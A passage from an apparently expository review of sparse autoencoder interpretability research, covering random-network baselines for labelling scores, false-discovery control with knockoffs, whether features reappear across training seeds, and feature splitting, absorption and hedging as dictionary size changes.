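A high score might also reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on three kinds of random network. The first was Pythia before any training. The second had every weight replaced with random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they also fed a trained model a new random vector at each occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

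Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 latents from each SAE. On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. On the smallest models, scores were lower for the random networks than for the trained ones. Heap and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with ten times as much training data for the SAEs and saw similar results.

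One possible explanation is that a random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can assign a latent to that word, and a label for a single word is easy to write and check. In one randomised network, one latent responded most strongly to "Fest" in the names of festivals. Another latent responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer described it as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something, so even a latent this simple can get a bad label.

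Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores had hidden. For each latent they calculated the entropy of its activity over tokens,

H = −Σ p_t log p_t,

where p_t is the share of the latent's total strength that falls on token t in its top examples. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that responds only to "Fest" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it was generally lower, and the more varied a latent's tokens were, the worse its label tended to score. Only the trained model had latents that combined varied tokens with high scores, which is what one would expect of a latent that tracks a meaning shared by several words. Entropy alone is not a measure of abstractness, because the control also had high entropy, with latents that made no sense.

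Earlier work also supports the defenders of SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that labelling scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is a poor guide to language, where words already form a sparse code. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the data.

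### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In their "frozen decoder" baseline, every latent has a fixed random direction, and training adjusts only the encoder. In the "soft-frozen decoder", directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the "frozen encoder", the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The results for one SAE design (BatchTopK) at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were as follows:

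| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of best latent for a concept | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a single run, the average labelling score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder baseline and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Across two language models and three layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on concept accuracy and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is therefore too strong for some of these results.

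The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because training can still turn each latent a long way towards a concept. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting point, but this doesn't rule out a partial turn towards it.

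A label describes when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines train their encoders freely, so the relevant comparison for labels is the frozen encoder, where only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Labelling scores therefore did depend on whether the encoder was trained. Still, 30% of a dictionary of 73,728 latents would be about 22,000 latents with random encoder weights and labels scoring above 0.7, enough to supply a paper with many convincing examples.

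Their other experiment used artificial data whose true directions were known. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, some much more common than others, and gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and sparsity. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Real activations may differ from this data, in which the directions occurred independently, but the result shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features.

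### Dead salmon and control tasks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to have no relevant mechanism. Its example is a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

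Correcting for multiple comparisons would deal with the correlations, but not with effects that are large compared with chance and yet no larger than in a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends randomised networks as the baseline. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network or use a partly trained version, depending on which explanation they want to rule out.

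Probing research already had a similar safeguard. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang kept the network and randomised the labels. In a control task, each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe that scores 97% on identifying parts of speech and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of 7 points. A probe that scores 95% and 70% on the same tasks has a selectivity of 25 points, and gives better evidence that the activations themselves encode parts of speech.

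These baselines show that a high average score is not enough to establish that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, but they do not show that any particular label is wrong. A latent in a random network that responds to "Fest" does detect "Fest", so its label can be correct on the text reading even though the network has learned nothing. A high score therefore does not by itself support the model reading. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

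### Comparison with human annotations

If people have already marked where a concept occurs, researchers can calculate precision and recall directly. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for the image models CLIP and DINOv2, using photographs of birds annotated with 312 attributes and everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. For each concept, they found the latent with the highest F1, or a group of up to three latents that together matched the annotations better.

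When Klotz and colleagues replaced trained SAEs with untrained ones or with random activations, average F1 fell clearly, while an existing score for whether a latent responds to similar images barely changed. But untrained SAEs also matched the annotations better as their dictionaries grew, because a larger dictionary has more latents that could match by chance, so they subtract the untrained SAE's score when comparing sizes. Trained SAEs still scored well below linear probes, which suggests that much of the information about these concepts is in the activations but not in any single latent or small group of latents.

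A latent can match the annotations for the wrong reason. The four strongest images for a latent matched to "sports ball" all had to do with tennis, and one had no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example a bird with a plain or a spotted breast. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes that differ by an object the editor had removed. They measured whether the matched latents activated when the attribute appeared and stopped when it disappeared. The score was near zero for untrained SAEs and random activations.

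Some birds with visibly striped breasts were not annotated as "striped", which would count against a latent that correctly responded to them. Other errors came from the latents, as when those matched to "orange upperparts" responded to birds with orange underparts. The method starts from a list of concepts and looks for latents that match them, so it cannot check the labels of any other latents. It has only been applied here to images, so the figures may not hold for language models.

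### Kinds of labelling failure

A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the latent has no clear meaning to describe. DECODE is an interactive tool that helps people tell these apart. It shows them a latent's examples alongside three explainers' descriptions, and they sort the latents into five categories:

- *Well-explained*: the descriptions fit the pattern in the examples.
- *Missed syntax*: the descriptions leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared word fragment.
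- *Missed context*: the descriptions leave out a shared topic, domain or tone.
- *Noisy activation*: the examples have no coherent pattern.
- *Incoherent splitting*: two latents divide one concept arbitrarily.

In one case of incoherent splitting, a latent responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own latent. Each label looked accurate until an expert compared the two.

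Three experts used DECODE on 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B. Each assigned a final category to about 100 latents by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. This process classed 45–51% of the latents as well-explained and 84–89% of the others as noisy. If these figures are roughly right, better SAEs would help more than better explainers. A rule that applied the tool's default thresholds to the scores alone accepted 58% of the noisy latents as well-explained. It identified only 10% of them as noisy, compared with 67–87% in the experts' results.

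These percentages are uncertain, however. The classifier's extended judgements had an average F1 of only 0.23–0.29 across the categories when compared with 233 latents that one of the researchers had categorised with help from a language model. Kim and colleagues also note that some "noisy" latents may have several meanings, or a meaning that appears in the model's output rather than in the text that activates them.

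### Knockoffs and false discoveries

A researcher who looks for latents related to sentiment among thousands of candidates will find some by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits such false discoveries with knockoffs, a method from statistics. For each latent, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents but was made without using the sentiment labels. A logistic regression then predicts sentiment from the latents and copies together. The statistic for latent j is

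W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|,

where β_j is the weight on the latent and β̃_j the weight on its copy. If the latent adds nothing to what the others reveal about sentiment, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method selects every latent with W_j ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

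(1 + number with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q,

and q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar took the 512 latents with the highest average strength from an SAE on Pythia-70M, ran them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and set q to 0.1. The method selected 129 latents. For 129 to pass, at most 11 latents could have had a W_j of −t or below. If the copies have the right distribution, no more than 10% of the selected latents are false discoveries, on average over repetitions. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, which only roughly fits strengths that are never negative and often exactly zero.

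The remaining 75% of latents need not be noise or spurious correlations, although Enkhbayar describes them that way. A latent for legal vocabulary could have an accurate label and no connection with sentiment. Two latents that carry the same information about sentiment could both fail, since neither adds much to the other.

Selection does not support a label either. If enthusiastic reviewers use more exclamation marks, a latent that tracks exclamation marks could pass the test under the label "praise". Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method does not show what a selected latent represents or whether the model uses it. It establishes that a latent is relevant to a task, not that its label is correct. Even if researchers tested latents against annotations of the labelled concept instead of sentiment, a latent that detected only a tenth of the cases could still pass.

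## Whether repeated training runs find the same features

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a researcher labels a latent "deception", retrains the SAE with another seed and finds nothing like it, the original latent may have resulted from the particular starting weights. Several groups have therefore trained SAEs repeatedly on the same activations and counted the latents that reappeared. The share that reappeared ranges from 3% to over 90%, partly because the SAEs differ and partly because the groups count matches differently.

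### Comparing two dictionaries

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 512 in one run has no special connection with latent 512 in another. Researchers match latents by their decoder directions, usually with cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest match in the other SAE, even if several latents end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latents A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1, and 0.2 and 0.3 with B2. Under the nearest-match rule both are paired with B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and leaves A2 with B2, at a cosine of only 0.3.

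The choice of rule matters little in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and got nearly identical sets of matched latents. The threshold matters more. Most studies count a match at a cosine of 0.7 or above, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This is still well above chance. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others would have a cosine of only about 0.14. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked this by randomly rotating one of two real dictionaries, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7.

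### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict definition of a shared feature. They matched latents between two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired the same two latents with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. For TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared between two seeds. For SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Even when they compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

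Some of these unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated. On average, though, latents shared across more seeds had higher labelling scores.

How many features reappear depends heavily on the type of SAE and its settings. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, and less when more latents were active per token. Lim and colleagues saw an extreme drop on Pythia 70M, where 64% of the dictionary reappeared in both of the other seeds with 64 active latents per token, but only 3% did with 256. Most of the latents were dead at 256, but even among the live ones only about 16% reappeared.

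Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had reported over 90% overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found TopK SAEs more consistent, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 after one-to-one matching, which does not mean that 80% of features were shared. Different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the disagreement, according to a discussion cited in *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026).

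### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the stability of each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, chose one as the anchor, and for each of its latents counted the number X_i of the other N = 95 SAEs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability is

p̂_i = X_i / N.

A latent with a match in 76 of the 95 SAEs has p̂ = 0.8. The mean p̂ was about 0.75. They called a latent stable if p̂ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE types, about 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, but another of their tables gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size.

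Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Among latents with good labelling scores, the explanations of unstable latents used the word "substring" more often than those of stable latents (39% compared with 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% compared with 32%). A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tro", while a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

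Stable latents also contributed much more to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some stable latents in one test and four times as many unstable ones in another, because unstable latents fire rarely. Removing the unstable latents barely reduced the explained variance and changed GPT-2's next-token predictions only modestly. Removing the stable ones had clearly larger effects on both. Low frequency alone does not explain the difference, because four average unstable latents fire on more tokens in total than one average stable latent.

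They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents had high labelling scores, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments, but most of the stable group disappeared. Checking whether latents reappear across training runs can therefore detect a failure that labelling scores do not.

### Why 30% and 75% are not comparable

Paulo and Belrose's 30% and Gerasimov and colleagues' 75% both describe overlap between pairs of SAEs. The mean of p̂ over the anchor's latents equals the share of those latents that have a match in another run, averaged over the 95 runs. The averaging therefore doesn't explain the gap between the two figures, and the gap need not mean that the papers disagree about how stable SAEs are.

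However, Paulo and Belrose counted a match only when both encoder and decoder agreed, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder. One figure also comes from SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in an 8-billion-parameter model, and the other from SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on the residual stream of GPT-2. Nobody can tell from the two figures how much each difference contributes to the gap. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a lenient count and a stricter one for the same SAEs, which avoids part of this problem.

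Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order and varied only the starting weights. Lim and colleagues expect this to make the runs easier to match, so fully independent runs might overlap less.

### Noise or a different choice of directions

An unstable latent might be noise, a direction that training happened to settle on and that corresponds to nothing in the model. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, Paulo and Belrose attributed the differences between seeds to the SAE loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. This explains how two runs can learn different latents, but it doesn't establish whether those latents correspond to anything in the model.

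The two runs may also have found the same structure but divided it up differently. Suppose a concept occupies a plane in the model's activation space. One SAE covers the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. For an activation of length 1 at 0 degrees, the first SAE needs one latent with strength 1. The second can rebuild it exactly using the latents at 60 and 300 degrees, each with strength 1. Every direction in one SAE has a cosine of at most 0.5 with every direction in the other, so a researcher using the 0.7 threshold would report no shared features, even though both SAEs describe the same plane.

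Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2. The directions of unstable latents were less spread out than those of stable latents, effectively occupying about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions instead of about 620. Subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance. Stronger evidence for a shared region is that the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own main directions did. So the region was largely the same across runs, even though the individual directions changed.

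Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that the mechanism can work. They built activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. This fits a theorem that Song and colleagues adapted to TopK SAEs. The dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its directions, if the SAE reconstructs sufficiently varied data perfectly with k latents at a time and no two different sets of k strengths produce the same activation. Directions in a single plane violate the last condition because any three of them can be combined in more than one way to give the same result. On artificial data designed to meet the theorem's conditions, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with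 an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

Real models seem to contain concepts of this kind. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied manifolds, curved surfaces along which a concept varies continuously, in Llama 3.1 8B. Days of the week lie around a loop, for example, and years along a curve. The SAEs spread each manifold over many latents that each responded to part of it, rather than using a small, fixed group for the whole manifold. Some latents for years responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a manifold can be divided up in many equally good ways, so different seeds can give different but valid sets of latents. In that case, the name "year" may belong to the group of latents, with no single latent measuring the whole concept.

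It is unknown how many unstable latents arise in this way, and Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not establish it for every case. Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more stable. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region gives a run more possible directions to learn. Of the six statistics they tried, crowding best predicted stability, with an AUROC of 0.82. One explanation they suggest is that crowded regions hold important concepts, to which every run assigns many latents.

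### Reappearing directions and reliable scores

In a crowded region, a latent might reach the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues ruled this out by comparing latents' activations on the same tokens. A stable latent's activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of its match in another seed, and of at most 0.03 with those of the second-best match.

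This correlation is much closer to what psychologists mean by reliability than a count of matching directions, because it compares two sets of scores for the same texts. The 0.90 figure covers only latents whose directions had already matched, so it is not an estimate for the whole dictionary.

Score reliability matters because it limits how closely a measure can agree with anything else. Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus random error. If the errors in two measures x and y are unrelated to each other and to the true values, only the true parts can produce a correlation, and

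r_xy ≤ √(r_xx · r_yy),

where r_xy is the correlation between the measures and r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities. Suppose x is a "deception" latent whose strengths correlate 0.90 with those of its match in another seed, and y is a set of human ratings of deception with a reliability of 0.80. The highest correlation to expect between them is √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.85. If the observed correlation is 0.60, random error can't account for the whole shortfall, and the latent and the raters are probably measuring partly different things. With a latent whose reliability was only 0.20, the limit would be √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.40.

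The bound applies to the correlation between scores, not to whether directions reappear. Using Paulo and Belrose's 0.30 as r_xx in the formula would be a mistake, because 0.30 is the share of latents that had a partner and does not measure how well one latent's scores agree with another's. The latent for Supreme Court citations had no partner, but it could still correlate strongly with human annotations of such citations.

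Even with the right kind of number, the bound is a better guide to what a researcher should expect from retraining than to the validity of one latent already in use. A trained latent's strengths are perfectly repeatable, so in one sense its r_xx is 1. Using the correlation between seeds as r_xx counts whatever is peculiar to one training run as error. If that peculiar part carries information about deception, the latent can exceed the bound.

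### What more stable dictionaries cost

One way to get more stable features is to use another type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. (HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to reconstruct well at several values of k.)

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
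| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, every increase in stable latents came with worse reconstruction. More training reduced the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAEs, but with up to 10 billion tokens, that share levelled off at about 8%.

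In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed requiring each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations or, in a relaxed version, to stay close to one. On image models, archetypal SAEs were much more stable across seeds than ordinary TopK SAEs, which had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. Fel and colleagues reported that the relaxed version reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs.

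Brzozowski and Chung traced much of this stability to the starting point. Archetypal SAEs normally use the centres of clusters in the data as their initial directions. These were the same in every run, so the dictionaries matched perfectly before training started. If two runs agree because they started in the same place, their agreement is not evidence that the data determined their features. On Pythia 160M, two archetypal SAEs finished with an average cosine of 0.83 and explained 76% of the variance, while two ordinary TopK SAEs that started from the same cluster centres reached 0.89 and 91%. Archetypal SAEs given different random starts converged more slowly than ordinary ones. The experiments covered only one layer of one language model and a single class of images, so the archetypal constraint may help elsewhere.

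Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its average labelling score rose from 0.82 to 0.85. It did slightly worse on two tests of whether researchers can remove one concept without disturbing others. The main drawback is that researchers must train several SAEs to obtain one. Selecting the latents that reappear most often could also discard those for rare concepts, since unstable latents tend to fire less often. The further training made some of the selected latents less stable again.

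*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a method that takes less compute. The method forces the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, which leaves training less freedom to arrive at different solutions. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries more similar across seeds, nearly eliminated dead latents and generally improved reconstruction. Its effects on larger models are unknown.

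### Stable features with wrong names

None of these remedies tests whether a latent's label is correct. If a language model mislabels a latent for courtroom language as "deception", the latent may still reappear in every run, because each run uses the same activations. It could have a p̂ of 1 and a reliability of 0.95 without measuring deception.

A feature that reappears in another training run may also get the same label. Song and colleagues found that dictionaries with more similar directions also received more similar automatic explanations. This helps researchers who want to carry labels over from one SAE to the next, but an explainer given much the same court transcripts after every run is likely to repeat any mistake it makes about them.

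## Whether features survive a change of dictionary size

Researchers who retrain an SAE often want a larger one, with room for more concepts. Suppose they have labelled a latent "starts with S" in an SAE with 16,000 latents. In one with 65,000, they may find a latent that seems to fit the same name but fires on fewer of the words that start with S, or several latents that divide those words among them. In October 2026, three researchers at Cornell University published results that contradict much of the usual view, which is that latents become narrower as dictionaries grow and a name therefore holds only for one size.

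### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues described it in 2023, using the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three latents took its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. A split can also leave the dictionary with no latent for the general concept. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), one latent detects commas and another detects question marks, but none detects punctuation in general.

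*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified a variant that is harder to notice, which it named feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short". But if the direction of the "short" latent includes some of the "starts with S" direction, that latent can represent both facts alone. The "starts with S" latent then doesn't fire on "short", and the SAE uses one fewer active latent without losing accuracy.

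They also showed why training favours it. Let f₁ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and f₂ its direction for "short", perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. The word "sun" has the activation f₁, and "short" has f₁ + f₂. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of absorption:

encoder directions: e₁ = f₁ − δf₂, e₂ = f₂

decoder directions: d₁ = f₁, d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

On "sun" the two latents have strengths 1 and 0. On "short" they have strengths 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

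(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂,

which is exact for every δ. The strengths on "short" add up to 2 − δ. An L1 penalty is therefore smallest at δ = 1, where the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short" at all.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that this argument compares SAEs within only one family, so it does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs. The argument also allows d₂ to be longer than 1, while many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction. Fixing the length reduces the saving but does not remove it. At δ = 1, the "short" latent would need a strength of √2, so the total would fall from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1.

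Chanin and colleagues then trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only together with another, it absorbed the more general one. When the general direction varied in strength, its latent still fired when both were present, but at about 0.22 instead of 1, which they called partial absorption. A TopK-style SAE has no penalty on activation strength, but it also showed absorption, because absorbing a direction frees an active latent for something else.

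*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general condition. Training recovers features stably if switching one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. Independent features meet this condition, but a feature for words that start with S and a feature for the word "short" do not, because when the first is off, the second must be off too.

These arguments describe the best solutions, which training may not reach. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained on artificial data with nested features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of true directions or merged features in the way the theory predicts. The theory explains why absorption is advantageous, but measuring how much of it occurs in a given SAE requires testing that SAE.

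### Errors that do not average out

Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 words that start with S, and other latents have absorbed 150 of them. The "starts with S" latent can fire on at most 850 of the 1,000, so its recall cannot exceed 85%. Absorption creates no false positives, so if the latent fires only on S words, its precision is still 100%, and every example of it firing that a researcher looks at will support the label.

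The misses are also systematic. If a latent missed 15% of cases at random, a researcher could divide its count by 0.85 and get roughly the right total for any long document. But an absorbing latent fires in its place on the same words every time, so the correction depends on which words a document contains. Suppose two collections each contain 1,000 S words, and absorbed words make up 5% of them in the first and 30% in the second. The latent then fires 950 times in the first and 700 in the second, which is an example of differential item functioning.

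The worst case for an auditor is a general latent that does not activate on one whole kind of example. If a latent for insurance fraud absorbed the "deception" direction, the "deception" latent could work well on most texts but fail on nearly every document from an insurer.

### First letters in Gemma Scope

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real SAEs using the first letter of a word, because this concept has a known answer for every word. Their main tests used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its language model Gemma 2 2B. The prompts gave the model a few words with their first letters, followed by another word whose first letter it had to supply. As the standard for each letter, they used a linear probe trained on the model's activations at that word.

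For each letter, the chosen latent was the one whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. No SAE's latents matched the probes' F1 scores. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

In one SAE at layer 3, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the answer "S", but had no significant effect once the probe's direction was removed from the latent. The model had therefore been using the S direction in this latent to identify the word's first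 letter.

Absorption is easy to confuse with an ordinary split, in which the information stays in latents that a researcher can easily find. In one SAE, for example, one latent fired on lowercase "l" and another on capital "L". Chanin and colleagues looked for splits using k-sparse probing, which trains a linear probe on only the k most useful latents. They counted a split when adding one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent made much difference.

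They then looked for words that the full probe classified correctly but on which all the split latents were silent. A word counted as absorbed if one latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer (at least 1.0 more than the next) and a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025. The absorption rate is

absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S words. If the split latents miss 200 of them and 150 of those 200 pass the test, the rate is 150/1,000, or 0.15.

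Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, average rates reached about 0.35. These figures are probably too low, because the test ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a concept together. The test also stops working after layer 17, because the model has already moved the spelling information to another token by then.

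It is unclear how far the rates apply to other concepts. A given word always starts with the same letter, so the narrow feature (the word) never occurs without the general one (its first letter), whereas lying and insurance fraud overlap less consistently. Absorption was weaker in one of the artificial tests, where the narrow feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. In that test, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. The rates are also measured against a probe, which may detect information in a form the model does not use.

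### Hedging, sparsity and nested dictionaries

In 2025 Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso described a problem other than absorption that occurs when a dictionary is too small, which they called feature hedging. When two concepts are correlated and the SAE has a latent for only one of them, training mixes part of the other into that latent. Suppose half of all courtroom passages also involve lying, and the SAE has a latent for courtrooms but none for lying. Let f₁ be the direction for courtrooms and f₂ the direction for lying. If the latent has the direction f₁, its squared error is 0 on half of the passages and 1 on the rest, an average of 0.5. If it has the direction f₁ + 0.5f₂, the error is 0.25 on every passage. Reducing the error therefore produces a latent that partly represents lying, even though it would be named "courtroom".

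Hedging is worst in small dictionaries and absorption tends to increase in large ones, so changing the size alone trades one error for the other. The other main setting is the number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that an SAE with too few active latents also mixes correlated features, which makes its directions more alike, and that researchers can use this similarity to help choose that number.

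Matryoshka SAEs change how the dictionary is trained. The version that Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025 trains a series of dictionaries, each contained in the next, and requires each one to reconstruct the activation on its own. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", the general latent has to fire on "short", because nothing else in that dictionary can represent the S. Zaigrajew and colleagues proposed a version that nests the number of active latents instead.

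Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested both versions on image activations, along with four other types of SAE, nearly all with 6,144 latents. They linked a general "parent" latent to a narrower "child" if the parent was active at least 90% of the time the child was, and compared how strongly the two fired. The Matryoshka SAEs generally did better than ordinary TopK SAEs. But even when parent and child fired together, the parent tended to fire more weakly when the child fired more strongly, which they call soft absorption. A parent's strength is therefore a poor measure of how much of the general concept is present. The 90% rule also excludes the pairs with the most absorption of the ordinary kind.

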